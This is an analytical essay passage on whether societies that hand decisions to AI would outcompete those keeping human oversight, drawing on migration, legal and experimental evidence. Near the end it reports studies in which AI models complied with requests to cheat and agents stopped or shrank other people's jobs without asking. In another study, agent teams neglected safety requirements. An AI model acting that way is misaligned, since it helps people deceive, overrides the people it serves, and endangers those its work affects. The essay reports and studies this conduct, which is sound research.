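An experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, published in 2006, tested whether people would move to a community with stricter rules. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) explains that 84 people played 30 rounds, choosing between two communities before each round. In both, each player received 20 units of money and could keep them or put them into a common fund that benefited everyone there equally. Only one community then let players pay 1 unit to take 3 away from another member or to reward someone.

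At first only 37% of players chose the community with sanctions. They earned less, an average of 38.1 units against 44.4, because so many of them spent money punishing one another. But free-riders there soon had a reason to contribute. From the fifth round on, people who contributed a lot under sanctions earned more than free-riders in the other community. By the last round, 93% of players had chosen sanctions, and they gave almost everything to the common fund. The few who remained in the other community gave nothing.

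About 80% of newcomers contributed more as soon as they moved to the community with sanctions, and 63% immediately began punishing others, although they could have left paying for this to someone else. In a follow-up, Gürerk showed new players the results of earlier games, and they were less reluctant to join that community.

People can therefore come to prefer a community they first avoided. A society with strict human oversight of AI, or one run by AI, might attract few people at first and many later, once its benefits appeared. But the players could move every round at no cost, nobody could turn them away, and they could see what everyone earned. Migrants between countries rarely have any of these advantages.

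Richerson and Boyd argued in a 2008 essay in *Nature* that "immigration generates far more cultural evolution today than does conquest". Hawks is sceptical in *How much was migration a creative force for culture change?* He points out that an institution depends on many shared habits, so newcomers who lack them can damage it. He also points out that Japan used foreign ideas effectively between 1860 and 1930 without mass immigration. Richerson and Boyd's comparison with conquest is still plausible, mostly because conquest has become so rare.

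### Would people leave a society run by AI?

Migrants respond to how well they would live in a country, which can differ greatly from how much it produces. The World Economic Forum (2017) reports that conflict, famine and disaster were driving people from Syria, South Sudan and Congo, while Albanians wanted to leave because of high unemployment. If AI made Avel rich but left most of its people without an income, they would have reason to leave, but people from elsewhere would try to move there if Avel shared the proceeds and kept its streets safe.

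High output alone does not make people want to stay. Ray and Pugliese found in *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low* that 40% of American women aged 15 to 44 would move abroad permanently if they could, up from 10% in 2014, even though the American economy grew for most of that time.

Migrants also don't insist on a say in government. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, is about as popular a destination among South Asians as the United States. Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and hardly any of them can become citizens. They came for work, and most never had a vote there to lose. Migration therefore rewards a society for treating its residents well, but does little directly to support human control of government. If AI governed well, migration would favour handing it all decisions, at least until an irreversible failure.

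El Salvador may be an example of people accepting fewer checks on power in return for safety. Its government has jailed more than 80,000 people under emergency powers since 2022 and abolished presidential term limits in 2025, while murders have fallen steeply. Ray and Pugliese report that the share of adults who would like to leave the country fell to 25% in 2025, after exceeding 50% in several earlier years. But the share also fell sharply in Honduras, whose crackdown was much milder, so tighter American immigration policy may explain part of the change in both countries.

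Departures can also make a society less likely to correct itself. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that if the most dissatisfied people can leave easily, fewer remain to demand improvement. If the Avelians who most dislike AI rule move to Boren, Avel loses its best critics and the two societies become more different. This raises F_ST, whereas random movement lowers it.

### Borders

Far more people would like to move abroad than do. Ray and Pugliese estimate that 900 million adults, 15% of the total, would like to live permanently in another country, but the world's migrant population grows by fewer than 9 million people a year. Money, family and language keep many people at home, and border controls stop many who try to move. IOM's *World Migration Report 2026* argues that closing legal routes pushes people onto more dangerous ones without stopping migration. Even so, arrivals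 in the United States slowed sharply after it tightened its policies.

Skilled workers face borders too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. The United States still has more of them than any other country. Of the countries in that report, India had the largest net outflow of AI workers in 2025, more than double Canada's, according to ThePrint. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) also found a 19% drop in international moves by people with PhDs. A few hundred leading AI researchers could matter more to a country's growth than a hundred thousand other migrants, but probably only while AI research depends on people.

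A government can also stop people from leaving. About 2.7 million people, many of them young and well trained, left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, from a population of about 18 million. That is 1.2% a year. The government then built the Berlin Wall, largely to keep more workers from leaving.

### The cost of losing people

Income from work makes up roughly 60% of output in many countries. If 1% of workers leave and everything else stays the same, output therefore falls by about 0.6%. When they move to a rival of the same size, its output rises by a similar amount, so the gap in growth is twice as large:

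change in growth gap = 2 × (share of output that depends on people) × (share of people who move each year)

The table shows how many percentage points net migration from Avel to Boren would take off Avel's growth advantage. The middle column uses the earlier example in which AI does all remote work, so output depends entirely on how many people do the remaining jobs. The last column assumes that only 5% of output depends on people.

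| Share of each population that moves, net, per year | Work earns 60% of output | AI does all remote work | AI does nearly all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12 points | 0.2 points | 0.01 points |
| 0.5% | 0.6 points | 1.0 points | 0.05 points |
| 1.2%, as in East Germany | 1.4 points | 2.4 points | 0.12 points |

At present, departures of 0.5% a year would cancel the low estimate of delegation's growth advantage, 0.5 points. If AI did all remote work, an exodus as large as East Germany's would nearly cancel the middle estimate of 2.6 points. Partial automation can thus make departures more damaging, because each person who remains essential supports more output. But when AI does nearly all the work, even that exodus barely reduces Avel's output. These figures assume that those who leave are as productive as everyone else and that Boren lets them in and has jobs for them.

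The American South went through a version of this change. About six million African Americans left the segregated South between 1910 and 1970 in the Great Migration, which the Mercatus Center (2020) calls the most famous case of people choosing a better government by moving. Landowners who depended on cheap Black labour tried to stop them. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), the economists Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu studied the Mississippi flood of 1927, which drove many Black families out of the flooded counties for good. Landowners there mechanised more than those in similar nearby counties that had not flooded.

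By the 1960s machines picked most of the cotton, and landowners had much less reason to treat their workers well enough to keep them. Departures can therefore speed up automation, which then makes further departures less of a loss. If unhappy workers left Avel, its government might replace them with AI instead of improving their lives.

Automation also changes what a society gains from newcomers. The Gulf states share oil wealth mainly with their citizens, and admit millions of foreigners because they need workers. If machines did the work, a newcomer would add little to output but would still need housing, medical care and perhaps a share of the national income. If output were fixed and shared equally, a 10% larger population would reduce each person's share by about 9%. Boren might then refuse people who want to leave Avel, even if it had welcomed such people when it needed dockworkers.

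Companies can still move, and their owners choose locations for profit. The AI company Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, partly to distance itself from US-China tensions. Companies today usually need workers nearby, so places that people avoid also struggle to attract business. An automated company could run its machines where no one wants to live. Avel could then attract Boren's companies by letting their AI act without approval, even as Avel's own residents tried to move to Boren.

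## How long can laws and institutions keep decisions with people?

If Boren's companies can cut costs by moving to Avel, Boren's government has a reason to drop its rules on human approval, but it may still keep them for decades. Institutional stickiness is the tendency of laws, routines and norms to persist even when another arrangement would work better. It slows the spread of delegation among societies where people still decide, and it also makes delegation hard to undo once a society has handed decisions over.

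### Why institutions are hard to copy

Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new practices spread, found that people adopt them sooner when they can watch them working and try them on a small scale. Boren can watch and try a piece of harbour software, but not Avel's whole way of governing. Visitors to Avel would not see how its courts, insurers and banks deal with the disputes that a fast port creates, and most Avelians would know only their own part of the system. A few officials in Boren could not try the arrangement alone, because a contract signed by an AI has little value until courts and banks recognise it.

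Governments can misunderstand their own institutions too. Boettke, Coyne and Leeson (2008), in *Institutional Stickiness and the New Development Economics*, describe Bali's water temples, which were places of worship but also set the irrigation schedule for the island's farmers. In the 1960s and 1970s the government promoted new varieties of rice and encouraged farmers to plant them continuously, whatever the temples' schedule. Harvests rose at first, but then water ran short, and pests and diseases spread. Human approvals in Boren might also have benefits that nobody has noticed. A clerk who signs payments may also be the one who hears that a supplier is in trouble, and the savings from removing her would show up well before the losses.

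People also benefit from following existing rules. *On the Origin of Distinct Institutional Trajectories*, by the economic historian Avner Greif, compares two groups of medieval Mediterranean merchants, the Genoese and the Maghribis, who were Jewish traders from the Muslim world. The two groups had similar ships, traded similar goods and knew the same kinds of contract. Both employed agents abroad, who could easily steal from them. In Greif's account, a Maghribi merchant would not hire an agent who had cheated any other Maghribi, so one theft could end a career. Genoese merchants did not punish agents on one another's behalf, and came to rely on written contracts and permanent courts.

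A merchant in either group had little to gain from copying the other. The Maghribis knew about the bill of lading, a receipt that an agent could use to claim cargo at its destination, but they hardly ever used one because fellow Maghribis on board looked after the goods. The Genoese could not count on such help, so they developed the bill further. A Maghribi who stopped following the news about agents would have had to pay his own agents more to keep them honest.

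Historians dispute the Maghribi half of this comparison. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argue that the Maghribis used formal legal mechanisms, did business with outsiders, and left no evidence of a coalition that jointly punished cheats. Greif defends the contrast with Genoa in *The Maghribi traders* (2012). The growth of Genoa's courts is better documented than the informal system he attributes to the Maghribis.

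Boettke and his co-authors ask the related question of whether a transplanted institution will take hold. They expect customs that grew up locally to stick best, rules designed by a national government to stick less well, and rules designed by foreigners to stick worst unless they build on something local. After the Second World War, the American general Douglas MacArthur produced a draft constitution for Japan in ten days. Japanese politicians negotiated minor changes over eight months and presented it as their own. The constitution kept the emperor and the parliament, and the Japanese translation preserved some older political ideas. Japan did not amend it in the next 75 years.

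The amount of aid did not determine which transplanted institutions succeeded. Bosnia received about $1,400 per person in the two years after its war and Japan about $100, but Bosnia's new institutions never became self-sustaining. The theory's weakness is that its only measure of how well an institution fits local habits is whether the institution lasts. So it can explain almost any success after the fact but does little to predict whether Boren could run Avel's system.

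### How long copying takes

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after it was invented. The delay has shrunk from more than a century for steamships to less than a decade for the internet.

Institutions of government can take longer to spread. In 1809 Sweden appointed an ombudsman, an official who investigates citizens' complaints against the state. No other country copied the idea until Finland did in 1919. Denmark followed in 1955, and the office then spread to more than a hundred countries within about fifty years. New Zealand gave women the right to vote in national elections in 1893, and Switzerland did so 78 years later.

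Even a change in private contracts that any two people can make by themselves can take half a century to spread through a single city. According to Greif, 80% of the money that Genoese merchants invested through agents between 1155 and 1164 went into a type of partnership in which the agent supplied a third of the capital. By 1216, only 2 of 299 surviving trade contracts were of this type, because merchants had switched to one in which the agent usually supplied only labour. The comparison is rough, since one figure counts money and the other counts contracts, but it implies that the newer contract gained on the old one as fast as it would have with a growth advantage of about 11 percentage points a year.

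Japan in the late nineteenth century is the standard example of a society copying foreign institutions quickly under threat. Its new rulers took power in 1868, fifteen years after Perry's ships arrived. They abolished the feudal domains in 1871 and introduced compulsory schooling in 1872 and conscription in 1873. They modelled the navy and the post office on Britain's, the police on those of Paris, and the constitution of 1889 largely on Prussia's. Japan adopted Western legal codes partly to get rid of the courts that Western powers kept on its soil until 1899.

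The whole programme took about twenty years, even though the government feared for the country's independence and faced no elected parliament until 1890. It also had to defeat an army of former samurai in 1877. A democracy that felt less threatened would presumably move more slowly. The government copied individual pieces, such as the schools and conscription, much faster, and societies can copy delegation to AI in pieces too.

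### Did Japan give up the gun?

Allan Dafoe's account of how Japan rejected firearms follows the story Noel Perrin made famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in huge numbers. According to Perrin, the warrior class then went back to the sword under the Tokugawa shoguns.

Historians have found many more guns than this story implies. David Howell, who studies Tokugawa Japan, describes farmers who kept guns to drive boar and deer off their crops, under a licensing system that the authorities enforced unevenly. Feudal lords kept arsenals, and samurai kept studying gunnery. Gunsmithing also survived. In the early nineteenth century Kunitomo Ikkansai, from a famous village of gunsmiths, built air guns and then telescopes.

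Japanese guns did stop improving. Gunsmiths went on making matchlocks, which the user fires with a smouldering cord, long after European armies had replaced them. Japan fought no major war between 1638 and the 1860s, so its outdated guns did it no harm until foreign warships appeared. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a society can neglect a useful technology while no rival challenges it than that a society can refuse one. Boren competes with Avel for ships every day and could not expect two centuries without a challenge.

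### Laws that reserve decisions for people

For decades, European laws have restricted leaving important decisions to machines. A French law of 1978 barred judges from relying solely on an automated profile when ruling on a person's behaviour. The European Union (EU) adopted a broader rule in 1995, and its current form, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. The article covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may not leave these entirely to a computer unless the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary or another law permits it. When the exception is based on consent or a contract, the person can still demand that a human look at the case.

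The article also offers some protection against rubber stamping. In 2023 the EU's highest court heard a case about a German credit agency that calculated scores automatically and sold them to banks. The court ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily, even if a bank employee formally refuses the loan.

In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The member states seemed reluctant, and an early draft of their common position dropped the change, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The governments settled that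 position in October 2026, and Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. The two sides must then negotiate, and the existing article applies in the meantime.

Britain inherited the same rule from its time in the EU but has relaxed it, so organisations there can now delegate such decisions more freely than those in the EU. An act of June 2025 lets them automate most of these decisions as long as people can challenge the result and get a human review. It keeps tighter limits mainly for sensitive data such as health records.

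A newer rule, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, overrule their output and stop them. A system may still act immediately as long as somebody can step in, so the rule excludes only the last of the four steps in the scale of delegation, where no person can reverse what AI does. The Act also exempts systems built purely for military or national security purposes, the areas where rivalry between states is most dangerous.

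The oversight duty was to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it a few days beforehand. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in fields such as hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. For AI inside products such as medical devices, it will apply from August 2028. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also lets the Commission limit the duty for some products if other EU safety law protects people at least as well.

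Competitiveness was part of the reason for the delay. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, traces the Omnibus partly to a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, notes that the Omnibus's backers promised businesses savings of €5 billion by 2029. The amending law gives the more practical explanation that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that starting on time would have raised costs. Both explanations are probably true. Late standards would have caused trouble in any year, but if Europe had been less worried about its rivals, it might have sped up work on the standards instead of postponing the start date.

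The promised savings equal about 0.03% of the EU's yearly output, so a small advantage was enough to change the law. The Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, while the postponement took less than eight months. Still, the legislators kept the duty itself. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission wanted the starting date to depend on its own later decision that standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates.

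The oversight duty was easier to change than Article 22, perhaps because it had never applied, so nobody had organised their work around it and few people would miss it. A right that people have used for years has courts, lawyers and campaigners to defend it.

Boren could go further and write human control into its constitution. That would make the rule harder to change, but constitutions are less durable than they look. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton calculated in 2009 that a typical national constitution since 1789 had lasted 19 years. (New constitutions often repeat large parts of old ones, so particular rules can last longer.)

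### What have governments handed over so far?

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella was already a virtual assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain official documents. Rama said decisions on tenders would pass to it step by step. But the decree that created the post made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and he kept the power to end the experiment.

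The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to draft laws and suggest amendments, and expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. It later gave an AI system an advisory seat in the cabinet. People still decide whether to enact what the AI proposes, so neither role counts as delegation under the definition used here. The country's plan to move half of federal services to agentic AI may involve much more delegation, although ministers remain in charge.

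Some ordinary government offices have delegated more. Since 2017, German law has let tax offices issue assessments without an official reviewing them, unless something in the file calls for a closer look. The software mostly applies fixed rules and is far simpler than Diella, but its decisions take effect. A taxpayer who objects gets a human review. Governments have thus delegated most where decisions are numerous, small and easy to reverse, while their high-level AI appointments have mainly been for publicity. The number of countries with an AI minister is therefore a very poor measure of how much power people have given up.

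### Why delegation is hard to undo

People lose skills that they stop using. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics followed experienced doctors who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which they found at least one growth that could turn into cancer fell from 28.4% before AI arrived to 22.4% a few months afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop, since the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. But if experienced specialists can lose skill within months, people who learn the job with AI from the start might never acquire it.

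States can lose skills as well. When Britain joined the European Community in 1973, it handed over its power to negotiate trade agreements. When it voted to take that power back in 2016, it had about 20 experienced trade negotiators, by one estimate at the time, against 600 at the European Commission. It recruited its chief negotiator from New Zealand and began to run its own trade policy in 2021, four and a half years after the vote.

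Britain succeeded because a treaty set out how to leave and because other countries still had negotiators to hire. A society that wanted to take decisions back from AI might have neither advantage. If Avel and every neighbouring port had closed their customs colleges, only the AI could train new officers. Avel's businesses would also have reorganised around one-hour clearance and would resist a return to the six-hour wait.

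Dropping an approval can take a day, while restoring one means finding offices, budgets and trained staff. This difference favours delegation even if it brings no growth advantage at all. Suppose that each year 2% of the societies that keep people in charge delegate instead, and 0.5% of those that have delegated go back. The share that delegates will settle at:

2 / (2 + 0.5) = 80%

If delegating societies cannot go back, their share keeps rising towards 100% and passes half after about 34 years. Maximal delegation is irreversible by definition, so a small yearly chance of taking that step would be enough to spread it, unless the societies that took it collapsed or lost ground to the others. This would be a ratchet rather than cultural group selection, because it requires no competition between societies.

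### What waiting costs

Suppose that Avel delegates and gains a lasting growth advantage, while Boren's laws hold it back for a time. If the growth advantage is g and the delay is t years, Boren's economy shrinks relative to Avel's by:

1 − e^(−gt)

The table applies this to several delays. Japan took about 20 years to rebuild its state after 1868, and 45 years is Comin and Hobijn's average delay for countries adopting new technologies.

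| Boren's delay | Advantage of 0.5 points | 1 point | 10 points | 27 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% smaller | 5% | 39% | 74% |
| 20 years | 10% smaller | 18% | 86% | Over 99% |
| 45 years | 20% smaller | 36% | 99% | Over 99% |

The table omits the middle estimate of delegation's growth advantage, 2.6 points, because that advantage lasts only ten years, after which Boren would stop falling further behind.

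Countries can live with the smaller losses in the table. Between 2000 and 2019, Italy's economy grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than France's, so it shrank by nearly a fifth relative to France's. Italians complained about the slow growth at every election, but Italy remained independent and fairly rich, and it did not replace its institutions with French ones. A law that slowed Boren's growth by one percentage point a year could survive for a generation if its people cared about it.

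Waiting also lets Boren see whether Avel suffers a disaster before handing over its own last decisions, a benefit the table leaves out. If handing them over carries a 1.4% yearly risk of a disaster, as in the earlier example, Avel has a 25% chance of suffering one within twenty years.

If Avel's advantage were 10 points, Boren would fall to half its original size relative to Avel in seven years. Its military budget would fall by the same proportion relative to Avel's if both spent the same share of output on defence. At 1 point, the same decline would take 69 years, enough time for about seventeen elections in which Boren's voters could decide whether the law was still worth keeping.

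## Do the benefits of cooperation favour societies that keep people in charge?

Elections let Boren's voters decide which laws to keep, and they might also help Boren compete with Avel. According to the theory of cultural group selection, groups whose members cooperate tend to beat groups whose members don't, and people may pay taxes, fight and obey the law more willingly if they can influence their government. A society that took every decision away from its people could lose some of that cooperation. Whether the loss would hold the society back depends on how much it still needs its people.

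### Cooperation under threat

People cooperate much more when their group could be eliminated for earning less than other groups. *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 168 students in Valencia, who played in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student received 50 units and chose how many to put into a group account. Each unit in the account paid half a unit to each of the four members, so a contributor lost half a unit while the group gained one. Students contributed 35% of their units in the ordinary game, but 92% when they knew the lowest-earning third of groups would have to sit out the next ten rounds. Ranking the groups without removing any raised contributions only to 42%, and threatening to remove the lowest-earning individuals had almost no effect.

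Most of the cooperation stopped after the threat ended. Over the next ten rounds, contributions in the surviving groups fell from 85% to 28%.

Rivalry also makes people more willing to enforce cooperation. In their main experiment, Rebers and Koopmans let students pay 10 cents to take 30 cents from another member of their group. Students punished non-contributors more when their group had a rival, because rivalry made them more willing to punish if they expected others to punish too.

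These experiments explain how a united society could beat a divided one. They don't show that a united society could beat one run by AI, because developers can train AI agents to work for their group without an outside threat.

### Citizens, war and growth

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that war forced rulers to bargain with their subjects. Rulers needed money and soldiers from people who could hide their wealth, refuse to serve or rebel. In return, subjects gained parliaments and courts, and later pensions and votes. Britain conscripted millions of men during the First World War, and in 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, which almost tripled the electorate.

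Bargaining was only one way to raise an army, though. Tilly described Russia as a state that relied mainly on force, and the Soviet Union later defeated Germany without holding a free election. People have bargaining power when a state needs them, but this doesn't guarantee them a vote.

In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that since 1816 democracies had won 93% of the wars they started and 63% of those that others started against them, compared with 60% and 34% for dictatorships. They argue that this is mainly because leaders who face elections avoid wars they might lose, and because soldiers from democracies show more initiative. Michael Desch disputed the pattern in 2002, arguing that many of these wars were too unequal for the type of government to matter. In 2009 Alexander Downes included draws and separated states that joined a war late from those under attack,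 and found that democracies no longer had a statistically significant advantage.

Even if Reiter and Stam are right, soldiers' initiative would not matter in an army of machines. Their point about leaders could still hold, because a president who can lose an election has a reason to avoid losing a war. But voters may care less about wars in which none of their relatives can die.

The evidence on growth is easier to compare with the gains from delegation. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, studied 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, when there were 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. Countries often become democratic during a recession, which makes new democracies look worse than they are, so the study adjusts for each country's recent output. It estimates that democracy raises output per person by about 20% over 25 years. As a yearly rate,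 this is:

ln(1.20) / 25 = 0.0073, or about 0.7 percentage points

The gain comes slowly. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not noticeably richer after five or six years, and only a little richer after 10 to 15. A government that judged Boren by its last few years of growth would miss most of the benefit.

Other economists find a smaller effect, or none. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let the effect differ between countries and found an average gain of about 10%. He also found that dropping as little as 3% to 7% of the observations makes some of the 2019 study's results statistically insignificant. Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026), in *The Political U*, separated full autocracies from "hybrid" regimes, which mix elections with weak checks on those in power. They found that democracies and full autocracies were about equally rich,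 while hybrid regimes were about 20% poorer than either.

*Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025) even finds that democracy has recently harmed growth. Between 2001 and 2019, annual growth was 2.2 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in democracy (roughly the difference between Mexico and Denmark). Satellite measurements of night-time light show a similar pattern, so false statistics from dictatorships do not explain it. Narita suggests that populism and protectionism weakened trade and investment in democracies.

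| Study | Estimated effect of democracy | Effect on yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | 20% more output per person after 25 years | +0.7 points |
| Eberhardt | 10% more in the long run | +0.4 points, if it takes 25 years |
| Campos and colleagues | No clear difference from full autocracy | About 0 |
| Narita | Slower growth in 2001–2019 | −2.2 points per standard deviation |

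Narita's estimate is probably too large. China and the United States are three standard deviations apart in democracy, so the estimate would attribute 6.6 percentage points of the difference in their yearly growth to their political systems, which is almost the whole difference in that period. But China also started much poorer and could copy existing technology. Narita adjusts for countries' starting income, but relies on events such as colonial settlement to isolate the effect of democracy, and these may affect growth in other ways. There are also so few countries that studies of this kind can reliably detect only large effects.

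The safest conclusion is that democracy makes growth steadier. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025) reviews the research and finds this effect, but no general advantage in average growth. Steadiness itself slightly raises long-run growth, because making up for a bad year takes more than an equally good one. If two countries have the same average yearly growth, but its standard deviation is 3 points in one and 6 in the other, the steadier one grows about 0.14 points a year faster in the long run.

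If Avel lost the whole benefit that Acemoglu and colleagues estimate, its growth would fall by 0.7 points a year. That is more than the low estimate of delegation's growth advantage (0.5 points) but only about a quarter of the middle estimate (2.6 points). The comparison is indirect, because all these studies compare rule by many people with rule by a few, and none includes a country governed by AI.

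The result for hybrid regimes may be relevant to societies that hand decisions to AI in practice but not in law. Campos and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that investors in hybrid regimes are uncertain because written rules differ widely from actual practice. If Avel's ministers signed whatever their AI proposed, a shipping company might not know whether to trust a minister's promise or the AI's next decision.

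### Does delegation make people more cooperative?

Handing a decision to a machine can help people keep a promise. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) gave each member of a six-person group 40 units. In each of ten rounds, players paid 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the group reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90% chance of losing everything.

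Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves, compared with 13 of 15 when each player chose one of five simple programs to play for them, and seven of eight when players set the program's rules themselves. Greed or anger at the others could not make a player with a program stop paying halfway through. But groups that mixed people with programs did no better than groups of people alone, and with so few groups, the whole difference between people and programs could easily be chance.

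In a larger and less encouraging follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied 115 groups of four, which had to raise 80 units or face a 50% chance of losing whatever they had left. People who programmed an agent to play for them contributed in more rounds. But when players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups playing for themselves succeeded, a significantly higher rate than among groups that delegated. With only three amounts to choose from, the two kinds of group did about equally well. Groups that delegated overshot and undershot the target by more, and split the contributions less equally.

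The players then got a surprise second game and could reprogram their agents for it. With three amounts to choose from, delegating groups had contributed an average of 92 units in the first game, when they needed only 80. In the second, they contributed almost exactly 80. Groups that had failed tended to raise their contributions. Players had to stick with their programs for ten rounds but could then correct them. A society could get the same benefit by letting AI carry out a budget for a year while keeping the power to write the next one.

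Delegation can also make cheating easier. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and 75% were honest when they gave a machine exact rules for what to report. About 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them profit from a lie without having to spell it out.

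AI models were also more likely than people to comply with requests for outright cheating. Human assistants complied only 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied about 60% of the time in a tax evasion test and 95% of the time in a dice test. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and an explicit ban at the end of the instructions greatly reduced cheating. But a state that replaces officials with machines also loses some people who would have refused an illegal order.

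These results are compatible because the games differ in their incentives and in how players delegate. In the collective-risk game, a player who pays too little may lose her own money, and choosing a program makes her decide in advance how much to pay. In the dice game, a lie harms nobody in the group, and the dial lets a player get one without explicitly asking for it. Delegation should therefore strengthen cooperation when people have to state what they will contribute and share the consequences of failure, and weaken it when they can set a vague goal and others bear the harm.

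### Do AI agents cooperate with one another?

If every citizen and company in Avel had an AI agent, the agents would need to cooperate too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several people with a team in which each person had a separate agent. In one test, agents working for researchers shared a limited computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could send messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent serving everyone. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, more of them did nothing.

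About four to seven times per session, agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, while those based on Opus 5 never did. Sessions with this interference usually produced more valuable work overall, so competition between societies could favour agents that serve the group by overriding its members.

The teams' failures were often easy to fix, so the results don't necessarily mean that Avel should merge everyone's agents into one central system. In a test of booking urgent patients at a full clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70.5% of the time, and clearer instructions raised this to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Adding an agent to lead the team helped in the computing test.

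AI agents can act less safely in a team than alone, even when they all share a goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by a team of nine agents than for software built by a single agent. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the job and often ignored a danger they would have dealt with alone.

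Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably solve the problem, but making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and writing down what safety required did. Human organisations use much the same methods. Still, competition may be slow to force their adoption, because the less safe software was also cheaper to run. A hospital using it would save money immediately but might not notice the missed cases until much later.

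Copies of one model can also hinder each other by thinking alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents using a model called Sol completed an average of 6 out of 8 jobs. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, and giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. The agents asked for one of the resources about equally often in both cases, so the different numbers helped by spreading those requests more evenly across groups.

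None of these weaknesses seems lasting enough to keep people in charge. People had centuries to develop committees, chains of command and rules for queues, while developers have been building large teams of AI agents for only a few years.

### Would people accept decisions made by AI?

People cooperate less when they know AI is deciding for the other side. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ran an online experiment with 3,552 people, most of whom played games for money. In some games, ChatGPT decided for the other player, who still received the winnings. The share of people who trusted the other player with money fell from 74% to 62%. In a game where each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, cooperation fell from 56% to 49%.

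Letting the other player tailor the AI to their own preferences did not restore cooperation. But when people didn't know whether they were dealing with a person or AI, they cooperated as much as when they knew it was a person, even though they expected many others to delegate. People therefore penalise open delegation. If Boren's merchants object to AI, Avel's government has a reason to put an official's name on the AI's decisions.

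Lower trust might slow a whole economy's growth. Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer (1997) compared 29 market economies in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* Annual growth was about 0.8 percentage points higher where the share of people who said that most people can be trusted was 10 points higher. If the 12-point fall in trust in the ChatGPT experiment had the same effect, delegation would lower annual growth by about 1 point. This estimate is very rough because trusting strangers in general differs from trusting ChatGPT in a game, and trust may be partly a result of growth.

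Rules also work better when people have chosen them. In *Institutions and Behavior* (Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, 2010), students voted on whether to fine players who betrayed a cooperative partner. A computer sometimes overrode the vote with a random choice. The same fine raised cooperation more when the students had voted for it than when the computer had imposed it. However, the computer had no expertise, and people might accept a rule from an AI that had governed them well for years.

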